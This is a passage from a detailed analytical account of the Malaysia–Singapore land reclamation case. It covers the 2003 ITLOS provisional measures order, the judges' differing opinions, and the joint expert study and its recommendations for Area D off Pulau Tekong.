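| 4: costs | Each country pays its own | Nothing |

The mandate in clause 1(a)(i) was broader than anything the two governments had clearly agreed. Malaysia had named two different subjects for the study, and Koh had accepted a scientific study without saying what it should examine. Even Chandrasekhara Rao described the agreed study first as one of the seabed and later as one of the effects of the reclamation. Under the order, the study would cover the effects of the reclamation as a whole, and the experts could propose remedies. The judges did not mention alternative shapes for Area D, but an expert who found the planned edge harmful could propose moving it.

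The experts were to "determine" the effects and "propose" remedies, so Singapore did not have to carry out their recommendations. However, part 2 of the Order also required Singapore to conduct its works "taking especially into account" the experts' reports. Singapore would still decide whether to suspend the works, but the Order strengthened Koh's promise to consider it. The evidence would now come from a group that Singapore had helped to set up rather than from Malaysia, and Singapore would have found it awkward to call that group's findings unsubstantiated.

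Clause 1(c) required Malaysia and Singapore to consult on such temporary measures at Area D, "including suspension or adjustment", as "may be found necessary" to ensure that the filling did not prejudice Singapore's ability to keep the commitments in paragraphs 85 to 87. The test was therefore whether the filling would make it harder for Singapore to change course, and Malaysia did not have to show that the filling itself damaged the sea. This test fits the physical facts, because filling behind the sheet piles mainly made the edge more expensive to move.

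The judges did not specify who would decide whether a measure was "necessary", or what would happen if the two governments disagreed. The governments had to consult "with a view to reaching a prompt agreement", which they could do honestly without ever agreeing. Until Singapore agreed to a measure, it could continue to fill Area D, subject only to the general ban on serious harm. The main study had the same weakness, because the experts could not start without terms of reference, and either government could delay those. When a journalist asked whether any clause prevented such delays, S. Jayakumar, Singapore's foreign minister, replied that there was no specific provision and that the judges expected both sides to act in good faith.

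### Should the filling have stopped?

Two of the judges who voted for the Order would have ordered stronger measures. Cot thought the right measure was to suspend filling Area D until the study was finished. He found it hard to deny that works reaching to the edge of a neighbour's waters might affect that neighbour's rights. He wrote that if Malaysia did the same from its side, ships could no longer use the Calder channel.

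He also regarded the filling as irreversible, because Singapore would have to pack the fill firmly enough, in water up to 15 metres deep, to carry buildings dozens of metres high. Nobody could dredge that away at will. The argument is a good one for finished land but applies less well to Area D in 2003, where contractors were dumping soft clay. How much a year's pause would have preserved there depended on how much sand Singapore planned to put on the clay that year, which Malaysia had been trying to find out.

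Cot complained that Singapore had not said what a temporary pause in one area would cost. Singapore had spoken of tens of millions of dollars, but for a general halt. He thought it could bear the cost of a pause, since Koh had himself raised the possibility of a suspension, and an award of damages could compensate Singapore if the pause turned out to be unjustified. He also believed that Singapore already had a duty to stop, because of its promises and because parties to a case must not aggravate the dispute. His colleagues had not spelled this out, and he warned that the extent of the obligation remained uncertain.

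Lucky (2003), in *Opinion individuelle de M. le juge Lucky*, proposed a shorter pause in the filling, during which a joint assessment body set up by the two countries would report within three months on environmental damage and Malaysia's navigation rights. Roger Falconer had given the same period for testing other shapes with existing models, so the timetable was realistic for that part of the work. Lucky also saw the flaw in Singapore's offer to stop if Malaysia proved harm. He asked who would settle the question if Malaysia asserted that its rights were affected and Singapore denied it.

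His standard of proof is harder to reconcile with his conclusion. He required a very strong probability of serious future harm and said that conjecture and projections were not enough. Yet he found the standard met in the east, where Malaysia's evidence was mostly projections. He also suggested that states asking for interim measures might have to promise to pay for the resulting losses if they later lose the case. Some national courts require this, but he found no precedent in international law. Such a promise would have answered much of Singapore's complaint about cost and made Malaysia think harder about how wide a suspension it needed.

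Chandrasekhara Rao disagreed, seeing no evidence that filling Area D would cause irreparable prejudice or serious harm before the arbitrators could act. He read the Order as accepting Singapore's basic position that an objective study must come first and that any suspension or adjustment must follow from its findings. His reading fairly describes how the judges treated a general halt, but it is less convincing for Area D because clause 1(c) allows for suspension or adjustment while the study is still under way.

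### Were Singapore's promises enough?

Other judges doubted that the Order was needed. *Declaration of Judge Anderson* describes the urgency in paragraph 98 as "less than self-evident". Anderson reasoned that Singapore's commitments were already part of the situation and that a court must presume that states will keep their word. He would have recited the undertakings and encouraged the two governments to negotiate, as the International Court of Justice had done in the *Great Belt* case. He also feared that a second set of obligations in slightly different words might cause confusion.

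The President of ITLOS, Nelson (2003), wrote in *Déclaration de M. Nelson, Président* that his colleagues risked ordering Singapore to do what it had already pledged to do, and so neglecting the old principle that nobody may presume bad faith.

Their objection has some force against the parts of paragraph 106 that repeat Koh's offers, such as the exchange of information. But the judges also went beyond what he had offered. He had expected the study to take a year, and they set a deadline. They required an interim report on Area D and consultations on stopping the filling there, neither of which he had promised. They also settled the subject of the study, which he had left to later talks in which Singapore could have insisted on the seabed alone. Article 290 requires parties to comply promptly with provisional measures, so Malaysia could now point to a legal duty if the talks stalled. This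 was useful even if Singapore was acting in good faith, because the two governments had spent twenty months misunderstanding each other's offers, and a text that neither had drafted gave them less to argue about.

The *Joint Declaration of Judges ad hoc Hossain and Oxman* gave the clearest defence of the Order. The judges thought the most urgent need was a joint process for dealing with the two countries' immediate concerns. This process needed a common base of information and evaluation "that can command the confidence of both parties", together with consultations on Area D. Their view gave paragraph 98 a practical meaning, since another study by one side alone would have changed little. Both judges had also been appointed to the Annex VII tribunal, and they stressed that their votes did not commit them on any question that might come before it.

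The judges voted unanimously for the Order but disagreed about how far it should go. Cot and Lucky thought the danger in the eastern strait justified a pause in reclamation, which the Order did not impose. Anderson and Nelson doubted that any binding measures were needed. All four could accept a joint study because it did not require them to decide which government was right about the strait.

### The precautionary principle

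The precautionary principle holds, roughly, that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for failing to prevent serious environmental harm. Both governments relied on some version of it. Lauterpacht acknowledged that lawyers disagree about its status, but argued that a state planning potentially harmful work must show those who may be affected that there is no real likelihood of harm. This would have moved the burden of proof to Singapore.

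Singapore had argued in writing that the principle does not apply when studies show no foreseeable serious harm. In court, Michael Reisman made the milder argument that the principle obliges a state to prepare rigorously despite uncertainty, and said that Singapore had done so. He then quoted Judge Wolfrum's warning in the *MOX Plant* case that interim measures would become automatic if a state needed only to argue with some plausibility that the sea was at serious risk. This is a serious problem for Lauterpacht's version, because any large project near a border carries some risk that nobody can rule out, and a neighbour could stop almost any such project by citing that risk.

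Singapore's written version of the principle has the same flaw as its view of the duty to consult, because whether the principle applies would depend on the builder's own studies. Chandrasekhara Rao thought Singapore would have met the burden of proof if it had been placed on Singapore, since Malaysia had not seriously challenged its material. But that material had the gap the judges noted in paragraph 95.

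In their reasoning, the judges wrote only of "prudence and caution" and did not rule on the precautionary principle. They had used the same words in the *Southern Bluefin Tuna* cases, and in 2011 the seabed chamber of ITLOS held that the precautionary approach was implicit in that earlier order. If the words carry the same meaning here, the judges applied a mild form of precaution. Uncertainty about harm obliged the two countries to find out more and Singapore to avoid serious damage in the meantime, but it did not oblige Singapore to stop the reclamation. A possibility of harm that "cannot be excluded" was enough to justify a study, because a study costs little and does no harm if the fear proves groundless, but a suspension would have needed better evidence.

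### How each government read the Order

Singapore declared itself satisfied within hours. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *MFA Spokesman's Comments on Judgement* (2003), the spokesman correctly said that the decision supported Singapore's view that it had no need to stop work at Tuas or Tekong. He also said that it upheld Singapore's position that the works fully complied with international law, but this was incorrect because the judges had left that question to the arbitrators.

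Jayakumar and Mah were more careful when they met journalists the next day, according to the transcript from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Jayakumar emphasized that the Order only reflected assurances Singapore had freely given, and cited Chandrasekhara Rao in support. He did not mention Cot or Lucky. Mah said that the judges had unanimously refused to stop the works, which is true of the text they voted for but leaves out that two of them would have stopped part of the works. He promised that Singapore would explain Area D to the experts and deal with any harm they found, and was confident that they would find no significant harm.

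Malaysia's reaction is known mainly from the same Singaporean press conference, so the account may be incomplete or inexact. Jayakumar said that Malaysia's foreign minister, Syed Hamid, and its deputy prime minister, Abdullah Badawi, had acknowledged that the judges had not ordered a suspension. Badawi would have preferred one, and hoped that the two sides would set up the body of experts as soon as possible. Mah complained that the Malaysian media had made "a big play" of part 2 of the Order, the ban on serious harm. One outside account, India Environment Portal's *Knotty issue* (2003), had a similar emphasis. It opened with the instruction to Singapore not to damage the marine environment or Malaysian interests, before reporting that the judges had rejected a complete suspension. Its wording was looser than that of the Order, which forbade only irreparable prejudice to Malaysia's rights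 and serious harm to the marine environment.

The wording of the Order made it easy for each government to tell its public that it had won something. Singapore had kept its dredgers working, and Malaysia had obtained an outside examination of the whole project. The governments' readings of the Order differed most over Area D. Mah told the journalists that Singapore was neither speeding up the works nor slowing them down, and was "just carrying on as per normal". The filling would continue while officials worked out who the experts should be and what they should study.

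## How the expert group was chosen and run, October 2003 to November 2004

The Order gave the experts a year from 8 October 2003, and the two governments spent the first three months setting up the group. *KL to contact Singapore on expert group* (2003), in the Malaysian daily *The Star*, reported that Malaysia's foreign ministry had instructions to contact Singapore within five days. But officials scheduled their first talks for 20 to 22 November, behind closed doors in Putrajaya, Malaysia's administrative capital. The governments appointed the experts in January 2004, according to *Penghakiman Tribunal Antarabangsa untuk Undang-Undang Laut (ITLOS) dalam Isu Penambakan Wilayah* (Jasni, Alatas and Syed Abdullah, 2015), one of the few Malaysian accounts. Its third author, Sharifah Mastura, had testified for Malaysia in Hamburg.

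The judges had asked for the group "promptly", and appointing it took three months. That was slow by the judges' standard but quick for these two governments, which had held no meetings on the subject in the eighteen months before August 2003. Each government also had to report to ITLOS by 9 January 2004, which may have sped up the appointments.

Politics helped too. Abdullah Badawi succeeded Mahathir Mohamad as Malaysia's prime minister at the end of October 2003. When the governments settled in April 2005, Tommy Koh told journalists that relations had improved over the previous year and a half. That period covers all of the experts' work, so it is hard to tell how much of the group's success came from how the governments set it up and how much from their new wish to get along.

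### The four members

The governments settled on four professors. Malaysia appointed Roger Falconer and Christopher Fleming, both from the United Kingdom. Singapore appointed Kees d'Angremond from the Netherlands and William Kamphuis from Canada. Falconer and d'Angremond co-chaired the group. *The Land Reclamation Case* (Koh and Lin, 2006), which Singapore's agent wrote with the lawyer Jolene Lin, gives the fullest account of these arrangements.

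Koh's later recollections are less reliable. In his speech *In Praise of Cheong Koon Hean*, Koh (2017) described both of Singapore's appointees as Dutch. He also said that the judges had adopted his own suggestion of an expert group. He had offered a joint study in court, but Malaysia had already proposed one in its note of 22 August 2003.

### How independent were they?

The Order called for "independent experts", but the two chairmen, Falconer and d'Angremond, did not fit that description well. Four months before the appointments, Malaysia's agent had introduced Falconer to the judges as his delegation's technical expert, and Falconer had defended the Malaysian forecasts under cross-examination. The minutes published by ITLOS list d'Angremond among Singapore's advisers. Neither Fleming nor Kamphuis appears in either delegation, so the governments could evidently find coastal engineers who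 had played no part in the hearing, but they still chose Falconer and d'Angremond as chairmen.

The four experts were independent in the limited sense that none came from Malaysia or Singapore and the two chairmen were academics rather than officials. Singapore's negotiators went further and wrote in their book that "an impartial third party" had ascertained the facts. The excerpt was published with *Book on land reclamation dispute between Singapore and Malaysia launched* (Chua, 2013). Jasni and colleagues wrote that Malaysia appointed its two experts to represent it (*mewakili* in Malay). The Malaysian wording is closer to how the governments made the appointments, however the four acted afterwards.

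The group had ten months at most, so it made sense to appoint people who already knew the case. Falconer knew the Malaysian shore and most of the irrigation department's report, and he had a way of testing other shapes for Area D. D'Angremond presumably knew Singapore's material equally well from advising its delegation.

Trust was probably the more important reason. Hossain and Oxman had wanted a common base of information that both parties could trust. It is much harder for a government to reject an adverse finding signed by its own appointee than one signed by a stranger. A signature is also more informative when it goes against the signer's known leaning. Falconer had told the judges that he feared for the seabed off Pularek, and d'Angremond had advised a government that denied any significant harm, so any report they both signed had to satisfy two people who had started from opposite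 sides. Koh and Lin thought the final report's unanimity made it difficult for either government to refuse it as a basis for talks.

The risks were partiality and deadlock. Falconer had publicly called the Malaysian forecast cautious, after a review that the Malaysian department had paid for, and he would now help decide whether that forecast was right. Changing his view would mean retracting sworn testimony, which is uncomfortable even for an honest scientist. The group had four members, including two chairmen, so nobody could break a tie, whereas the Annex VII tribunal had five members.

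Koh and Lin describe no casting vote or other rule for resolving disagreement within the group, and the 2005 settlement agreement does not mention one either. If the experts had split two against two, each government would have had two professors on its side, roughly as in September 2003 but with better measurements.

When four engineers have to agree on a report, they may all sign it because they interpret the data the same way or because each pair has made concessions, and an outsider cannot tell which from the signatures. Koh and Lin attribute much of the group's success to how well the four got on. This is plausible, but two other governments that copied the arrangement could not count on their experts getting on as well.

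### The terms of reference

The governments needed several rounds of negotiation to agree on what the experts should study. Either could have stalled at this stage, since the Order set no penalty for delay. Koh and Lin do not quote the terms of reference or date the agreement, but other documents give a partial outline of the terms.

The study covered both projects. The preamble to the settlement agreement, attached to the Annex VII tribunal's award of September 2005, names Pulau Tekong and the Tuas View Extension. So the experts also examined the western works at Tuas, although the judges had refused interim measures there.

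According to Yeo (2005), in *Remarks In Parliament By Singapore Foreign Minister George Yeo*, the experts also had to determine which adverse effects had occurred or would occur. Malaysia had complained of damage already done, but its evidence in Hamburg consisted mostly of forecasts. The study had to cover both to test the fishermen's complaints as well as the forecasts that made up most of Malaysia's case.

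The experts appear to have had some freedom to decide what counted as an effect, which was sensible given that the governments had spent two years disagreeing about it. Lim (2005), in *Reclamation works*, a newspaper report on the settlement, wrote that they drew up a list of 57 categories to study, from fishing to navigational safety and the movement of sediment. Koh described the 57 as impacts that the experts had identified, so the list may have taken shape during the work.

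### DHI and the two liaison officers

The two governments jointly hired DHI Water and Environment, a Danish consulting and research organisation, to carry out the detailed studies that the four professors could not do by themselves. According to Jasni and colleagues, DHI helped with the fieldwork. Koh and Lin write that DHI produced a "rigorous (and voluminous)" study under great time pressure, and that the experts examined it before writing their own report.

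The Order had not mentioned a contractor. The resulting arrangement was much like Malaysia's August 2003 proposal for a study by one international firm, except that a panel of professors now acted as an intermediary between the firm and the governments. The arrangement also reduced the risk of deadlock, because the four experts worked from one set of studies instead of comparing two rival ones.

The settlement agreement and Koh and Lin's account both record that the governments appointed DHI jointly, but neither explains how they selected it or whether other firms competed. DHI had one earlier connection with the dispute, since Malaysia's irrigation department had used DHI's modelling software for the forecasts that Mastura read out in Hamburg. A model's forecasts depend heavily on the measurements that engineers put into it, and Singapore's main complaint in 2003 had been that Malaysia lacked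 field data, but Singapore could still have objected that DHI would be judging results from its own product.

Each government also appointed an official as its liaison with the experts. Singapore chose Cheong Koon Hean, and Malaysia chose Rosnani Ibrahim, the director-general of its Department of Environment. Besides liaising, the two jointly administered DHI's contract, and Koh said in his 2017 speech that they "supervised" the fact-finding. Cheong, who had presented Singapore's technical case to the judges, was now helping to run the inquiry into that case, with Rosnani as a counterweight.

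On the day of the settlement, Cheong told journalists that she and Rosnani had each led a team of technical officials, according to Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Transcript of Press Conference by Professor Tommy Koh* (2005). When a discussion became difficult, the two women had breakfast together, because "it's hard to have fifty people talking together". Cheong saw their job as bringing the specialists to a common view that both sides were comfortable enough with to proceed. Chua reports that one meeting in Putrajaya ended so late that the coach driver, who was due at another job, left the Singapore delegation, including Koh, at a petrol station in Johor.

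These arrangements limited the study's independence more than the experts' past work did. DHI's clients were the two governments, and their officials discussed the study while it was under way. This let each side point out mistakes early and see how the conclusions were reached, which probably made the report easier to accept. It also gave each side a chance to press for milder conclusions. Cheong said Singapore could not agree with every part of the study and expected her Malaysian colleagues to say the same, which is some evidence that the officials did not get everything they wanted.

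Most of the praise for the process comes from Singapore, whose government was pleased with the outcome. Jasni and colleagues agree that the work went well and professionally, but their passage on the experts draws closely on Koh and Lin's article. The Singapore Government's *Joint Press Statement* (2005), issued in January 2005 in the name of both governments, is better evidence of Malaysia's view. In it, the two governments thanked the experts for their "capable and professional" work.

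Koh put the cost of the study, including DHI's work, at S$8 million for the two governments together, but did not say how they divided it. That is less than 0.5 per cent of the S$1,758 million in contracts that Singapore had awarded for the eastern project by September 2003, and well below the tens of millions of dollars that Singapore had expected a halt to cost. Koh thought the dispute had cost more than S$10 million, and perhaps much more, when each side's other expenses were included.

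### The timetable

| Date | Event | Compared with the Order |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October 2003 | ITLOS makes the Order | The one-year limit starts |
| 20–22 November 2003 | Dates set for the first talks in Putrajaya | Six weeks gone |
| January 2004 | The governments appoint the experts | About three months gone |
| 24 September 2004 | The governments send the interim report on Area D to ITLOS and the arbitrators | Due "as soon as possible"; two weeks of the year left |
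| 8 October 2004 | The one-year limit passes | Final report not yet complete |
| 19 October 2004 | The arbitrators extend the limit to 8 November | Eleven days after it passed |
| 5 November 2004 | The experts submit the final report | Four weeks after the original limit, three days before the new one |

The experts had about ten months for the study. Koh called it a 13-month study because he was counting from the Order. An overrun of four weeks is small for a study of ten months. Both governments asked for the extension, which the arbitrators could grant under their power to modify interim measures. The study was formally late for eleven days, but neither government used this as a pretext to back out.

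The delay to the interim report mattered more, because the governments needed evidence about the filling of Area D while the main study was still going on. Mah Bow Tan had said that both countries would have to take the words "as soon as possible" seriously. Yet the governments sent the report to ITLOS and the arbitrators in late September 2004, nearly a year after the Order and only six weeks before the final report. By then the year of filling was almost over, and the report could hardly influence it. The award gives the date of the covering letters rather than when the experts finished, so the officials may have seen the report somewhat earlier. Even so, Falconer had estimated that comparing other shapes would take three months, which means the experts could have given at least a preliminary answer by the spring of 2004.

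### Area D during the study

Singapore was free to continue reclaiming land at both sites while the experts worked. The Order had required the governments to discuss temporary measures at Area D, but the award's history of the case records no agreement on them, and neither Koh and Lin nor Yeo mentions one. They also give no figures for how much sand or clay the contractors put behind the steel sheet piles that year. It is therefore unclear whether Singapore limited the filling.

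There is better evidence that Singapore kept its narrower promise not to fix the final edge. The settlement agreement of April 2005 refers to the "existing" sheet piles on the eastern side of Area D, which Singapore still had to replace with a stone revetment. Yeo told parliament the following month that Singapore had not yet finalised the detailed design of the part the experts wanted to change and had no difficulty accepting their recommendations. This suggests that the filling had not made the shape too expensive to change, which was the danger the judges had tried to prevent.

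The award also lists no complaint from Malaysia about the filling and no request for stronger measures. Malaysia may have been satisfied with what it saw, or it may equally have decided that another dispute over Area D would put the study at risk.

### Why the arbitration waited

The Order did not stop the main case. The same day, Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that Singapore would continue to prepare for the hearing before the arbitrators. Two weeks later Koh was less definite, saying in the ministry's *Transcript of Professor Tommy Koh's interview with CNN's Atika Shubert* (2003) that the November talks would have to settle whether the arbitrators should go ahead or wait for the experts.

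The governments agreed to suspend the arbitration because, as Yeo explained, the case depended on the outcome of the study. The arbitrators could hardly rule on whether Singapore had harmed Malaysia's waters before anyone had established how the works affected those waters. Running both processes at once would also have given each side's lawyers a reason to attack the experts' work before it was finished.

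The arbitral panel continued to exist during the suspension. After consulting both governments at length, it adopted its rules of procedure on 19 July 2004, and in October it extended the experts' deadline. The two governments therefore had a fallback if the four experts split. Malaysia could have taken its claim, along with DHI's data, back to the panel, whose five members could decide by majority. The wait was harder on Malaysia than on Singapore, because reclamation could continue while the claim was suspended.

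The governments sent the final report to the arbitrators on 8 November 2004 and asked for a conference to present the study and describe their own talks. The experts presented the report to the two governments on 22 December, which formally ended their work. Jasni and colleagues state that both countries then classified it as secret. In Singapore, the secrecy cannot have lasted beyond May 2005, when Yeo told parliament that two ministries had put the report on their websites.

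## What the experts found and recommended

The four experts found no major impact from Singapore's works but recommended that Singapore change the shape of Area D. Singapore's ministers and officials summarised the experts' report, *Impact of Singapore Land Reclamations*, in April and May 2005. Ten years later, Jasni and colleagues listed six of its conclusions and reproduced one of its drawings, so they had probably seen at least part of it. The summaries agree on the totals but differ on how serious the measurable effects were and how completely the remedies would remove them.

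### How the study worked

The experts had to compare the strait before the works with the strait as it would be once Singapore had finished them. In 2004 nobody could measure either, so they had to do much of the comparison with a computer model. Judging by the recommendations, DHI's engineers calculated the currents for at least three coastlines: the old one, the one Singapore planned, and the planned one with the experts' changes. Lim reported that the changes would keep the strongest currents no more than 10% faster than before reclamation. That limit makes sense only if someone had calculated the currents for both the old coastline and the changed plan.

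Engineers normally test a model of this kind on the existing coast before using it to predict the effects of changing that coast. They enter the depth of the seabed and the tides at the model's open ends, run the model over a period with recorded measurements, and adjust settings such as the roughness of the bed until the calculated water levels match the measured ones. A later study of the same waters, *Shallow water hydrodynamics and tracer transport in Johor River Estuary*, followed this procedure and found good agreement between its model and both a tide gauge at the customs jetty in Johor Bahru and observed currents. It then calculated that the reclamation at Tekong narrows the channel and significantly speeds up the water around the island.

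Lee and Zaharuddin (2015), in *Lagrangian Investigation on the Compound Effects of Reclamation and Proposed Tidal Barrage*, also expected the works to alter the local flow. Both studies track drifting particles through a flow calculated with shallow-water equations, so the second is only weak independent confirmation of the first. But they support the basic mechanism Malaysia described in Hamburg.

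Sediment movement is harder to calculate than water flow. Engineers use the current to calculate the drag on the bed, then use the drag to calculate how much mud or sand the water can carry, and errors grow along the way. Roger Falconer based his figures for sand on a rule that the amount carried rises with the fifth power of the current's speed, so a model that overestimates the current by 10 per cent overestimates the sand by about 60 per cent.

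The experts could not answer every question on their list with a flow model. They concluded, for example, that parts of two Malaysian jetties were damaged before the reclamation began, a finding that required evidence about the jetties themselves. The study also included a fishing trial, which later became its most disputed part.

### The 57 impacts

Yeo gave Singapore's parliament the totals in May 2005, and Lim explained in her newspaper report what the grades meant.

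| Grade | Number of impacts | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Slight | 40 | Appears in mathematical models but is unlikely to be detectable in the field |
| Minor to moderate | 17 | Large enough to measure in the field |
| Major | 0 | Neither Yeo nor Lim gave a definition |

Jasni and colleagues give the best account of the 17 impacts. According to them, 14 came directly from changes in the speed of the current around the works, so slowing the current would reduce all 14. They also list erosion of the shore at two Malaysian jetties, Pularek and Tanjung Belungkor, and stronger waves in the Calder Harbour channel between Tekong and the Malaysian coast. The experts blamed the waves on the steel sheet piles around the reclamation. The erosion at the two jetties and the stronger waves may be the remaining three impacts, although the experts could equally have counted the jetties among the 14.

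The experts' finding on waves supported a forecast by Malaysia's irrigation department that Singapore had disputed. Their finding on the jetties was less clear-cut because they confirmed the erosion but also found older damage.

The total of 57 is a poor measure of how much harm the works did. One physical change, a faster current, accounts for 14 of the entries, and other engineers might have recorded it as one impact or as thirty. The share of slight impacts, about 70 per cent, therefore depends partly on how finely the experts divided the impacts. Neither Yeo nor Jasni and colleagues name the 40 slight impacts, so their summaries do not show whether Malaysia's separate fears about salinity, flushing and mangroves were borne out.

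An impact that the Johor experts graded "moderate" may not have been small. Singapore's national water agency, PUB, has used the same four grade names in assessing a floating solar project. Its assessors scored each effect on five criteria (importance, magnitude, permanence, recoverability and cumulative effect) and combined the scores into one number. For positive effects, a score of 7 to 36 counted as slight, 37 to 80 as minor, 81 to 115 as moderate and 116 to 180 as major, so a "moderate" effect could reach nearly two-thirds of the maximum. The Johor experts may have scored their impacts differently.

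The bottom of the scale also varies. The US Bureau of Ocean Energy Management's *Definitions of Potential Negative Impact Levels* uses "negligible" for effects that nobody can measure. An American official using those definitions would probably have called the 40 slight impacts negligible, and might not have counted them as impacts.

### Why a real change can escape measurement

When engineers run a model with two coastlines and keep everything else the same, any difference between the results, however small, comes from the coastline. In the real strait, other conditions change too. *Numerical Study on Mixing and Stratification in the Ebb-Dominant Johor Estuary* (Hasan, van Maren and Hin Fatt, 2013) examined how mixing there varies within each tide and between spring tides (the strongest of the fortnight) and neap tides (the weakest). Wind and rain also cause variation. An instrument on the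 seabed records the combined effect of all these changes.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how long it could take to detect a small change in the current. Suppose the strongest current on each outgoing tide averages 0.7 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 0.15 from tide to tide, and the new coast adds 0.01 metres per second. If engineers record *n* tides before the works and *n* tides after, the uncertainty (standard error) in the difference between the two averages is 0.15 × √(2/*n*). A common threshold for detecting a change is twice this uncertainty, which requires *n* to be 1,800. With two outgoing tides a day, engineers would need about two and a half years of measurements before the works and another two and a half after.

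Engineers can shorten the period of measurement needed by subtracting the predictable part of the tide, but they still need a record from before the reclamation. Nobody had one for the Malaysian side of the Johor Strait, so calculation was the only evidence the experts could have of a slight impact there.

This makes the slight impacts less certain as well as less worrying. A predicted change much smaller than the model's own errors may be an artefact, although errors that occur in both runs partly cancel. An effect too small to measure in one year can still accumulate. A seabed that rises by 2 millimetres a year would escape ordinary surveys for a long time but would be 10 centimetres higher after 50 years. Whether a "slight" impact deserves attention therefore depends on whether it builds up, which the grade alone does not show.

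### The bite and the nose

Yeo counted seven recommendations. The settlement agreement, whose text is in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Case concerning Land Reclamation by Singapore* (2005), lists the measures under six headings, one of which covers both the "bite" and the "nose". Counting those two separately gives seven, though the experts may have divided their list differently. All the measures concern the eastern strait. The experts had also studied Tuas and evidently saw no need for physical changes there.

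The bite is a piece cut out of the planned eastern shore of Area D to widen the Calder Harbour channel. The average speed of a current equals the flow divided by the channel's cross-sectional area. The widths and flow below are invented to bring the first two speeds close to Malaysia's forecast of a rise from 0.7 to 1.2 metres per second off Pularek.

| Illustrative case, with a flow of 10,000 cubic metres per second | Cross-section | Average speed |
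|---|---|---|
| Before reclamation: 1,200 m wide, 12 m deep | 14,400 m² | 0.69 m/s |
| Planned shoreline: 700 m wide, 12 m deep | 8,400 m² | 1.19 m/s |
| Bite adds 400 m of width, 12 m deep | 13,200 m² | 0.76 m/s |
| Same bite after silt reduces its depth to 6 m | 10,800 m² | 0.93 m/s |

With the bite, the current in this example is about 9 per cent faster than before the works, within the 10 per cent limit that Lim reported. Real channels are more complicated, because widening one also changes how much water flows through it. Tekong has a channel on each side, and a wider opening at Calder Harbour would draw some water away from Kuala Johor, north-west of the island. This probably explains why the experts expected the bite to slow the current at Calder Harbour first and "secondarily" at Kuala Johor.

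The last row of the table explains the recommendation to keep dredging. A newly widened stretch of channel tends to collect silt. If Singapore let the bite fill up, the channel would still look wide on a map but would carry much less water. The recommendation therefore commits Singapore to maintaining the agreed depth after construction ends. That depth is 12 metres below Chart Datum, the low-water level from which depths on nautical charts are measured.

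Limiting the increase in current speed to 10 per cent would not completely restore the old seabed conditions. Under the rule that fits Falconer's figures, a current that much faster can carry about 21 per cent more mud and 61 per cent more sand. These increases are far below the threefold and fifteenfold ones he had warned of, but engineers could plausibly measure them over time. At the press conference that Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs transcribed, officials described the remedy as more complete. Cheong Koon Hean said the bite would return the currents "more or less" to their original speeds, while Tommy Koh said simply that the speed would return to what it had been. Koh also said the experts' measures would "eliminate" the 17 impacts. Yeo later told parliament that they would "alleviate" them, which fits a 10 per cent limit better.

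The nose is an extra piece of land at the southern tip of Area D. Cheong explained it as a concession to Singapore's need for land, which would make up for the area lost in the bite. Jasni and colleagues say its purpose was to smooth the flow in and out of the two channels. The explanations are compatible, since engineers replacing the lost land would choose a place and a shape that guided the water. Singapore would build all of the nose inside its own port limits.

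### Currents at Changi, waves and jetties

The experts recommended rounding off Changi Finger, a narrow spur that Singapore had built years earlier during reclamation at Changi, on the main island. The spur was not part of either disputed project, but the finished works at Tekong would narrow the channel between Tekong and the spur. Water passing an abrupt corner tends to separate from the shore and form eddies, and a rounded spur would keep the flow smooth. The experts had examined the combined effect of the old and new land, which a study of the Tekong site alone could have missed.

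Accounts differ on how much danger the spur posed to ships. Cheong told journalists that navigational safety there was not a concern. Lim wrote that the recommended change would make navigation in the area safer, and Jasni and colleagues stated that the spur strengthened currents along Kuala Johor enough to affect shipping. Cheong said in the same answer that later reclamation would absorb the spur anyway, so Singapore gave up little by accepting the recommendation.

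To reduce the waves, the experts recommended replacing the steel sheet piles with the stone revetment that Singapore already planned. A smooth vertical wall reflects most of a wave's energy, and where the reflected wave meets the next one, the water can rise to almost twice the height of the original wave. On a rough stone slope, waves break and lose much of their energy among the stones. Singapore had made this argument in 2003 against a halt, and it was right about the remedy, though it had played down the problem. The experts also had to consider the order of work, because a revetment built along the wrong edge would have made the faster currents permanent. Singapore had to cut the bite into the design first and then build the revetment along the new line.

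The problem at the jetties was scour. Water speeds up around a pile and digs a hole at its foot, which can leave the jetty without support. Engineers usually protect the bed with stones or mats too heavy for the current to move. The experts recommended protecting the jetties at both Pularek and Tanjung Belungkor. This protection does not address the cause of the scour, as the bite does, but the jetties needed it because Singapore would take years to finish the new shoreline.

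The remaining recommendation concerned fishermen's losses. Koh explained that faster currents reduced their catch and made their boats more expensive to run. Both losses would end once the bite had slowed the water, so officials calculated them for a limited period, using Malaysian data on how many fishermen were affected. The calculation assumes that the fish would return as soon as the current slowed. That is reasonable if the fish were only avoiding fast water, but less so if the works had also damaged their feeding or breeding grounds.

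### The disputed evidence on fishing

Cheong did not think the experts had established that the fishermen were losing anything. She told journalists that the findings were "not that conclusive, because there was only one trial run", and that Singapore paid as part of a package. Her objection is sound, because catches change with the tide, the season, the weather and luck, and a single trial cannot separate these from the effect of the reclamation. Malaysia had also produced no estimate in Hamburg of the fish its people might lose, so the experts had little to compare their trial against.

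But one trial is equally weak evidence that the fishermen had lost little, so the finding of "no major impacts" is less secure for fishing than for currents. Cheong cited the small sample only to dispute the claim that Singapore would have to pay for. A better study would have repeated the trial across seasons and compared the affected grounds with similar waters beyond the reach of the works. The experts had only about ten months, and no later study could replace a record of catches from before 2000.

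The wider disagreement is harder to assess. Lim reported as fact that neither country fully agreed with the study, but the only evidence for Malaysia was Cheong's guess about her colleagues there. Even for Singapore, Cheong's only example of disagreement was fishing.

### Did the findings vindicate Singapore?

Singapore's government presented the report as a success. Yeo reminded parliament that Malaysia had alleged "serious and irreversible damage", and stressed that all four experts, including Malaysia's two appointees, had found no major impacts. Lim wrote that the findings were consistent with Singapore's own studies. A US diplomatic cable republished by the New Zealand news site Scoop summarised the result as "no major environmental ramifications", but also listed the changes Singapore had agreed to make.

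Jasni and colleagues argued instead that the report had confirmed Malaysia's original complaint, and that Koh's statements after it were inconsistent with his earlier confidence that the works did no harm. They are right that the experts found measurable effects. But they also write that the report confirmed pollution of Malaysian waters, although pollution appears in none of the six conclusions they list.

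Whether Singapore was right depends on the claim. Malaysia had asked for a halt because it feared serious harm, and Singapore was right that the works would not cause it. According to Yeo, the experts found that the works themselves had no major impacts, and the remedies addressed the lesser effects. If that is accurate, even the original shoreline would have caused no major harm, and Malaysia cannot say that the bite taken out of it prevented such harm.

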